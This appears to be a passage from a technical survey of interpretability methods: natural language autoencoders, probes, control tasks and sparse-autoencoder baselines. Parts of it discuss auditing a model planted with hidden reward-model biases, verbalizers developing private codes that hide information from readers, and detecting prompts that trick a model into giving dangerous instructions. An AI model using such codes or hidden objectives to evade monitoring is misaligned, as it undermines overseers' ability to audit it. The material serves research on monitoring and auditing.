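The intervention tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a direction that makes the model write about mice, which might happen whether or not the model had planned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another test in which the edit did not contain the desired output. They told the model in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which produced more odd answers than steering with a random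 vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading of this result too, in which the added vector may act like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised.

Both tests also add a direction to the activation, so neither concerns information that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Flipping one claim at a time

A more systematic test of individual claims came in July 2026. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released NLA for layer 20 of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured reconstruction by the cosine similarity between $\hat h$ and $h$, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect reconstruction is 1:

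$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f},$$

where $f$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. The NLA scored 0.84.

Dingeto then had a language model replace one specific claim in a description with a false alternative, and recomputed the score. He counted a claim as *grounded* if the change lowered $\tilde r$ by more than a threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

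The edits had to be small for this to work. Only 68% of another model's edits changed a single claim and nothing else, and the oversized edits inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model that Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99% of the time.

He calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Also, most of the specific claims were already false (about 75% in one sample), and replacing one false claim with another should not normally make the reconstruction worse.

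Other changes to the descriptions showed which parts the reconstructor relied on:

| Change to the description | Score $\tilde r$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.75 |
| Masking function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Substituting synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffling the words | 0.32 |
| Masking content words | 0.04 |

The reconstruction thus depends on the content words together, but very little on any one specific claim. Dingeto concludes that the score tracks the gist of the text.

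The loss can produce this result. For a given description $z$, the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the activations $h$ that lead to that description, $R(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$. Suppose the verbalizer adds kings' names to its descriptions of texts on Korean history, and the names are right no more often than chance. The names then carry no information about the activation, so the best reconstructor ignores them, and getting them right doesn't reduce the verbalizer's loss. Even if the reconstructor does use the names, a correct one may barely raise the FVE if the king's identity accounts for little of the variance in the activations.

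*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar contrast in a released NLA based on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The NLA's own description fitted better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than versions of itself with one claim changed in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with chance. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. If many of its claims are false, as Dingeto found, some comparisons had no correct answer.

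### Absent facts and private codes

Dingeto argues that the ungrounded claims occur mainly because the activation does not contain most of the specific facts. Probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist.

Those probes were linear, so they could have failed either because the fact was missing or because it was encoded nonlinearly. Dingeto also checked 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token. The logit lens ranked the true value among its top 50 tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, but in 10.1% at layer 27. Later layers may have copied those facts from earlier tokens, or the activation may already have held them in a form that neither method detects.

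To remove uncertainty about what an activation contains, Dingeto trained small transformers on stories made from templates. In each story, a name, a place and an object came before the token where he took the activation. An activity and an ending came after it, so the activation could not contain them.

NLAs for these models did develop private codes in all five standard training runs. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had learned to extract information from the wrong words, much as the decoders in Cunningham's experiment extracted hidden bits. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of false words that affected the score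 fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

The larger NLAs do not show the same problem. Paraphrasing did little damage in Anthropic's tests or in Dingeto's own audit of the Qwen NLA. Denamganaï found that rewording a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from another conversation.

### Training the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to restructure its sentences so that the reward counted them differently. His remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead. While the model trains, small linear classifiers read its activations and predict chosen facts $y$, such as which words have just appeared. The combined loss is

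$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{heads}}\big(h(\theta), y\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is its usual loss for predicting text and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts linearly readable.

In the story models, descriptions from newly trained NLAs then gave these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new linear probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The words in an NLA's descriptions were correct 44% of the time, up from 6%. For 64 chosen words, any worsening of text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

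RECAP covers only facts chosen beforehand, and researchers cannot use it without changing the model's weights. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 training steps after Dingeto removed the classifiers. RECAP does not help find nonlinearly encoded properties, because it works by making the model encode them linearly. A linear probe can then read them more accurately than the NLA does.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

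A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct description might come from that knowledge and not from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two older methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model without training the model further. LIT fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about all the activations at a layer. Neither method trains on reconstruction, so the results apply to NLAs only by analogy.

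By *privileged* information, Li and colleagues mean information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They used four controls:

- **The text alone.** They gave a language model the original text and the question, without any activations. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way. LIT also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes 38%.
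- **Text recovered from activations.** They trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had a language model answer from the recovered text. It also averaged about 64%. The activations thus retained enough of the text to explain LIT's score.
- **Invented people.** They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of people who do not exist. When a person's name suggested the right country, LIT was correct 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped, it was correct 3% of the time. With invented countries, it scored zero.
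- **A verbalizer that knows more than its target.** They taught the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the target model. Correct answers should then have disappeared, but LIT gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

The control with invented people is the most informative, because Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts. Still, the tests used layers 1 to 15, and the model may work out the answer only in later layers. In the last control, a score above zero does not prove that the verbalizer recalled the facts, because each question had at most ten possible answers and a verbalizer that knew them could get at least 10% right by guessing.

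This concern also applies to the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their NLA from the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the fabricated documents. When its descriptions named the fictional study, the activation may have only cued that knowledge. The activation did matter, however, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases but not reward models.

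### Answering questions from a list of concepts

The wording of a question can also give a verbalizer a hint about the answer, as when a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian. An NLA avoids this because its prompt is always the same. Predictive Concept Decoders (PCDs) allow questions but don't give them to the part that reads the activations.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds a PCD for Llama 3.1 8B. Its encoder has the same structure as a TopK sparse autoencoder, with 32,768 code units called concepts. For each token, the encoder keeps 16 concepts active and converts them back into a vector.

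The decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Llama. It receives these vectors and a question in English, but not the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

A PCD's decoder produces text instead of rebuilding activations, so a PCD is not strictly an autoencoder. In the first stage of training, the target model processes 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

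A PCD's encoder has limited power, so it is less likely to invent information than an NLA's verbalizer, but it can also discard more. Huang and colleagues tested whether PCDs could detect that a prompt had tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the PCD detected the danger in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in fewer than 30%. For a more complicated trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the PCD's success rate, so the limit was discarding useful information. The experiment does not show whether that information was nonlinearly encoded, because the researchers did not select properties that linear probes miss.

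Readers can compare a PCD's answer with the concepts that produced it, which they can't do with an NLA's description. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". The same description began with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may also be active in much text unrelated to law.

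## How the autoencoder can compute the property itself

An autoencoder's code can contain a property that the network never computed. Suppose a network adds two numbers. One layer stores $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, and the output step returns $a + b$. If a researcher trains an autoencoder with quadratic code units on this layer, one of the units may equal $ab$, even though the network never computes that product.

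The product even meets the definition of a nonlinearly encoded property. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and both have mean 0, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, ab) = \mathbb{E}[a^2 b] = \mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[b] = 0,$$

and the same holds for $b$. A linear probe on the layer therefore learns nothing about the product, while a quadratic probe recovers it perfectly. "Country" in BlueDot's classifier gave much the same pattern of scores, but there the later layers did depend on the property.

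### The objection step by step

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The property is a function of the input.
2. The activation retains enough of the input to determine the property.
3. A flexible enough reader can learn to compute the property from what the activation retains.
4. Therefore, a reader can succeed even if the network never computed the property.

A property that people label from a text's content depends only on the text. Other properties, such as whether the network is about to make a mistake, also depend on its weights. A reader that only recovers the text cannot compute these properties unless it learns during training how the network behaves.

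Language models do retain much of their input, as the tests of Patchscopes and LIT showed.

Whether a reader can learn the function depends on how much computation the function takes. A product needs only two squaring units, because $ab = \tfrac14[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2]$. Deciding whether a long number is prime takes far more, and a small reader is unlikely to learn it from a few thousand examples. If a small reader did succeed, the network had probably already done most of the computation. The objection is strongest for properties that are simple combinations of things the network stores anyway.

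### Shannon information and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the objection in terms of mutual information. A probe $q$ with cross-entropy $H_q(y \mid h)$ gives a lower bound on the information that an activation contains about a property:

$$I(h; y) \;\ge\; H(y) - H_q(y \mid h).$$

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on mutual information. Other researchers had asked whether a successful probe finds structure in the activations or just learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because mutual information does not distinguish the two.

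They also assume that no two sentences produce the same activation. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely. The activation then identifies the sentence, and it contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. For an encoder $E$ applied to the activation, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(E(h); y) \;\le\; I(h; y) = I(x; y),$$

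where $x$ is the sentence. The network and the autoencoder can therefore only make the property easier or harder to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed how much ease of extraction matters. They trained deep MLP probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of BERT, a language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet the estimate of this information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, because the probes could not learn everything from a limited training set. The researchers concluded that the field should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

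Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had recently proposed such a definition, the $\mathcal{V}$-information that the *LEACE* paper uses. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves from $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest it achieves without $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

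When the family is restricted, computation can create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains as much information in Shannon's sense as the original text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message makes the information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly describes nonlinear encodings as cases where total information may be high but usable information low.

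A network's layers can increase the usable information about a property, and a probe can measure the increase. This answers the claim that probing an activation can reveal nothing beyond what the sentence already contains. The same measure applies to the autoencoder. For linear regression, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals the amount of the property's variance that the regression explains. In the adding network, if $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1, the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information about the product is 0 from the activation and 1 from the code, so the encoder created all of it.

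But the calculation would give a similar result for "country" in BlueDot's classifier, a property the network does use. Usable information therefore measures how accessible a property is, but cannot show which of the two properties the network uses.

### Labels, reconstruction and prior knowledge

A property can get into an autoencoder's code in three ways without the network having computed it.

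**The encoder can learn the property from labels.** This can happen when the autoencoder and a probe are trained jointly, but not when the autoencoder is trained on reconstruction alone. A linear probe fitted to the frozen code cannot multiply code units together. Labels can still influence the result indirectly if a researcher trains fifty autoencoders and keeps the one whose code best predicts the property.

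**Reconstruction can produce the property as a by-product.** In the two-unit code for the interval example, the sum of the units was $|x|$, although the autoencoder only had to reconstruct $x$. A sparse code can likewise compute a product of two features. Suppose a layer stores the colour and the shape of an object along two directions, and every object is a blue square, a red square, a blue circle or a red circle. An autoencoder with one code unit for each colour and each shape needs two active units per object. An autoencoder with one unit for each of the four combinations needs only one, so a penalty on active units favours it, even without labels in training. A linear probe on that code can detect "blue square or red circle", which is an XOR, by adding two units, but a linear probe on the original two directions cannot detect it.

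**A pretrained reader can supply the property from its own knowledge.** Verbalizers can state facts that they learned in training and the target model never learned. Removing labels does not prevent this, because the verbalizer had the knowledge before it was trained on activations. A small autoencoder that starts from random weights has no such knowledge. For NLAs, the warm start on another model's summaries also worked much like training on labels, so it did not fully rule out the first route.

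### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Even if changing the property in the code changes the network's output in the right way, the network may not use the property. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this kind of intervention can be worthless as evidence when the code is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the activation.

Their subject is *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for an invertible map $\phi$ from the activation to a code in which a certain part, $z_1$, stands for one of these variables. The test works as follows:

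1. Run the network on two inputs and compute the codes $\phi(h)$ and $\phi(h')$.
2. Replace $z_1$ in the first code with $z_1$ from the second.
3. Convert the edited code back to an activation with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish from there.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives when its variable takes the value from the second input.

The share of matches is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The map and its inverse act as an encoder and decoder with perfect reconstruction, but the researcher trains them to make the outputs match the algorithm's.

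The theorem states that such a map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, with perfect accuracy, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
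- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the assumption about different activations, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that some language models may be unable to produce certain outputs, although this seems rare in practice.

The proof turns $\phi$ into a lookup table. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, so $\phi$ can give each activation a code whose entries appear in no other code. Any one entry then identifies the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm. Swapping entries between two codes usually creates a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation, so it is defined to use one that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires.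 The map contains all the logic of the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the final answer.

A map like this might exist without anyone being able to learn it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. They used reversible neural networks for the nonlinear maps and rotations or reflections for the linear ones. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA.

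In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, including before it began. The model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Nonlinear maps also reached perfect accuracy in untrained versions of the smaller models, two of which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

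In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, nonlinear maps matched two algorithms almost perfectly at every layer, and reached more than 80% accuracy even before the network was trained. For a third algorithm, which copies one of the vectors, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. On the sentence task, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order. This suggests testing how well a map generalises, but the maps for untrained networks did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

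A linear map can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing any function makes the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise between these extremes.

The result applies most directly to autoencoders whose codes are trained with labels. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction is not trained to match a chosen algorithm, so the theorem does not imply that its code will match one. But many codes give the same reconstructions, and a researcher who searches among them for one that passes an intervention test faces the same problem.

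### XORs that a linear probe can read

Sutter and colleagues warn that even a linear map may partly learn the task, so trusting only linear probes may not be entirely safe. In the experiments on the sentence task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as one would hope, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

A more surprising problem is Rohin Shah's claim that if a language model linearly represents two features, it also tends to linearly represent their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) tried to refute this with experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, but found that Shah was right. Linear probes could read XORs that seemed useless for predicting text, such as whether a text contained exactly one of the words "true" and "banana".

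A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from two features stored along two directions, so the activations must contain something more. One commenter suggested interference. If the same attention heads or neurons help to compute both features, each feature will look slightly different when the other is present. For features $a$ and $b$ that are 0 or 1, the activation is then

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w,$$

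where $u$ and $v$ are the features' directions and $w$ is the effect of the interference. Because $a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$, a probe with weights $p$ that satisfy $p \cdot u = 1$, $p \cdot v = 1$ and $p \cdot w = -2$ reads the XOR exactly. Such weights exist whenever none of the three vectors is a combination of the other two. If the interference is weak, the weights have to be large and they amplify noise, but the network need not have any use for the XOR.

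Another commenter passed random vectors of 1s and −1s through ten untrained MLP layers and found that XORs could become linearly readable too, if the inputs had some redundancy. Others proposed that language models compute many combinations of features early on because it is not yet clear which ones will be useful. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true. He also expected XORs to be less prominent in the activations than the features they combine.

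When someone else tried a similar test on a different model, linear probes were more than 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% when the activations contain only the two features, so this result is not evidence for an XOR direction. Some of Marks's own probes scored well below 50%, which he and another commenter traced to the small dataset of 3,000 statements, compared with 5,120 units in the layer. He then repeated the tests with 10,000 texts.

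A model also cannot make every XOR of many features linearly readable. A commenter used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that doing so for $n$ features takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions if XORs of three or more features are included. A layer with 5,120 units could therefore do it for at most 24 features.

Readable XORs can also mislead a probe trained on narrow data. If every training text is a news report, "names a country" and "names a country XOR is not a news report" have the same labels. A probe that learns the XOR direction will classify the training texts correctly but get every text that is not news wrong. Marks worried that no dataset could be varied enough to rule out all such combinations. Shah thought the problem would be rare, because probes tend to pick up the more prominent features.

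A linear probe's success is still stronger evidence than a nonlinear probe's, because it shows that the layers before the probe produced a direction that tracks the property, though not that later layers use that direction. In the adding network, the layers before the probe produced no such direction for the product.

### Can activations alone reveal what a network uses?

Some interpretability researchers argue that the problem affects every method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation, because such methods find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the network computes with.

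They give the example of a network that receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, although the pairs in the data happen to lie on a complicated curve. The activations will contain the curve, so an autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by learning it, even though the network ignores it. In their example of coloured shapes, an autoencoder learns "blue square" as a unit, while the network's later layers read colour and shape separately.

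A third example is a network that approximates $x^2$ by summing the outputs of ten ReLU units. The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that gives the sum. The other directions are side effects of the calculation. An autoencoder trained on the ten values gets no information about which direction the next layer uses.

Defenders of these methods reply that a layer's activations contain everything the later layers use from it, so they are a sensible place to start. They also argue that knowing a network represents red squares can be valuable, even if the network processes colour and shape separately, and that researchers can check afterwards whether a feature matters by removing it or steering with it.

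The critics answer that a direction close to the one the network uses, but not the same, would often pass such a check. They add that if researchers have to examine later layers to find the right features, analysing one layer in isolation was not enough. But they do not claim to have proved the approach hopeless. They also accept that sparse autoencoders do not always learn combinations. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, a code with one unit per combination needs nine active units, while a code with one unit per feature needs only six, so the sparsity penalty favours the separate units.

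Much of the disagreement is about what the methods are for. A layer's activations can show a lot about what information it makes available, but not whether the network uses a given property. A second network could store $a$ and $b$ in a layer exactly as the adding network does, but multiply them in later layers. The two layers would have the same activations, so an autoencoder trained on either would have the same code and the same FVE. The reconstruction loss therefore can't show that only the second network uses the product.

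The critics therefore propose using information from several layers, from gradients or from the weights. They concede that simple versions of these methods can also fail. If a layer only rotates the curve that the network ignores, an autoencoder trained on the activations before and after that layer will still learn the curve.

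## Tests that separate the network's information from the autoencoder's work

When a property appears in an autoencoder's code, several tests help show whether it came from the network. Each test rules out one alternative explanation, such as the probe having memorised its training labels. Researchers designed most of these tests for probes, but nearly all also work for a *reader*, which is an autoencoder together with a probe on its code.

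### Control tasks

A control task measures how well a reader can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

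$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, and obtained these results for its first layer above the word vectors:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

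The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective.

A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real labels, but it may not have. Selectivity also depends on the activations, because any probe scores higher on the control task if the activations make individual words easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another experiment in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether researchers can attribute control-task accuracy to the probe alone.

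Random labels test whether a probe can memorise, but not whether it can *compute* a simple, systematic property. Suppose a layer of 64 units stores two yes-or-no facts, $a$ and $b$, along separate directions. A probe that multiplies two weighted sums can compute their XOR perfectly. It has too few weights to memorise random labels for 10,000 words, so it would score little above 50% on the control task. Its selectivity would be almost 50 points, even though the probe, not the network, combined $a$ and $b$. The small quadratic probe that detected agreement between words from separate sentences could pass a control task in the same way.

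Hewitt and Liang saw signs of such combining in their probes' errors. The MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. They suspect the MLP probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately, then combined them.

A better control is to train the same reader on an arbitrary task of the same form. If the property is an XOR of two facts that the layer stores, the researcher can use pairs of other stored facts whose XOR would not help the network do its task. If the reader does equally well on those XORs, its success on the original property is not evidence that the network computed that property.

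A control can also test for one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position.

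Properties of whole texts need a different design. If every text gets its own random label, even a reader with a huge capacity to memorise scores 50% on new texts, because their labels are unpredictable. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs across texts. For "the text names a country", the researcher could give each country a random label and test the reader on new texts that name the same countries.

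### Inputs, earlier layers and untrained networks

Other tests run the same pipeline on activations that should not contain the results of the network's full computation. The usual choices are the network's input word vectors, the activations of earlier layers, and the activations of an untrained copy of the network. Each baseline needs its own autoencoder, with the same design, size and amount of training data, because an autoencoder trained on one layer may reconstruct another badly.

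If the reader scores better on the layer than on the input, the intermediate processing has made the property easier to read, whereas if the scores are equal, the network need not have done anything to make it readable. But subtracting one score from the other can hide information that the layer adds. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a layer that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer scores lower than the word vectors, even though it adds information they lack.

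Their solution is to give the probe the baseline $B$ and the activation $h$ together, and to compare that with the baseline alone:

$$\text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0]).$$

The zeros replace the activation so that both probes have inputs of the same length. In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much later layers.

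Conditional probing can overstate what a layer encodes when the probe is nonlinear. If the baseline contains only $a$ and the layer contains only $b$, a nonlinear probe that receives both can compute their XOR. The formula then attributes the whole property to the layer, though neither the layer nor the baseline encodes it. Hewitt and colleagues used only linear probes, which cannot compute an XOR from $a$ and $b$.

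Untrained networks are often strong baselines. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The two layers differed more in selectivity, at 20.6 and 31.4 respectively, because words were easier to identify in the untrained layer. For Othello-GPT, however, the nonlinear probe's error alone clearly distinguished the trained network from the untrained one.

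Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a code unit, they had a language model describe the texts on which the unit was active, then use that description to judge whether marked words in other examples had activated it.

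In many settings, these scores and the reconstruction measures were similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance. One possible explanation is that text already consists of many sparse features, and random layers largely preserve them. An SAE can then learn a unit for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing.

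The one difference was that units in later layers became less tied to single words in trained models but stayed specific to one or a few words in random models. An untrained baseline is therefore especially important for a property like "the text names a country", which a reader could detect from a list of words.

### Random autoencoders and repeated training

The autoencoder needs a random baseline too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with parts of them frozen at random values. One version had a random decoder and another a random encoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For causal editing, the researchers changed codes to alter a single fact in the model's output. The results included:

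| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU SAE) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK SAE) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the closest matches came from the version that could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a new component 0.6 times its length. For comparison, unrelated directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully random versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

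They did much better when a probe used only the single best code unit. In one comparison, an SAE with a trained decoder and one with a random decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and one with a random encoder reached 0.65. Chance correlations can inflate these scores, because the probe's unit was the best of 73,728. Comparison with a random encoder is also a fair test for nonlinearly encoded properties, since a random encoder can be enough in the interval example.

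Other comparisons favour trained SAEs. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, generated passages to match each feature's name and tested each feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Ordinary neurons and random directions responded to 36% to 66% of the mismatched passages, while SAE features responded to 2% to 4%. A test using only matching passages would not reveal this difference, because a random direction has a positive value on about half of all tokens.

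Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting weights shows which units depend on those weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer. They counted a unit as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some unit there was at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable units had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

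The network may encode a property even when an SAE has no unit for it. The unstable units together spanned much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. A unit could also reappear in every run without being part of the network's computation, as the "blue square" unit could in the example of coloured shapes.

### Description length and reader size

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much work a probe does to extract a property from activations, which accuracy does not show. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the property's labels to someone who already has the activations.

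In their *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next block, and so on:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

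Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $S$ is the number of blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

For example, suppose two probes reach the same final accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. If one probe trains on those 100 and then encodes each remaining label in 0.1 bits, its total is $100 + 90 = 190$ bits. If the other learns nothing useful until it has 500 labels, and then also uses 0.1 bits per label, its total is $100 + 400 + 50 = 550$ bits.

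On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. Description length was more sensible, at 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. It also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the first trained layer and 95.7% for a randomly initialized one, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

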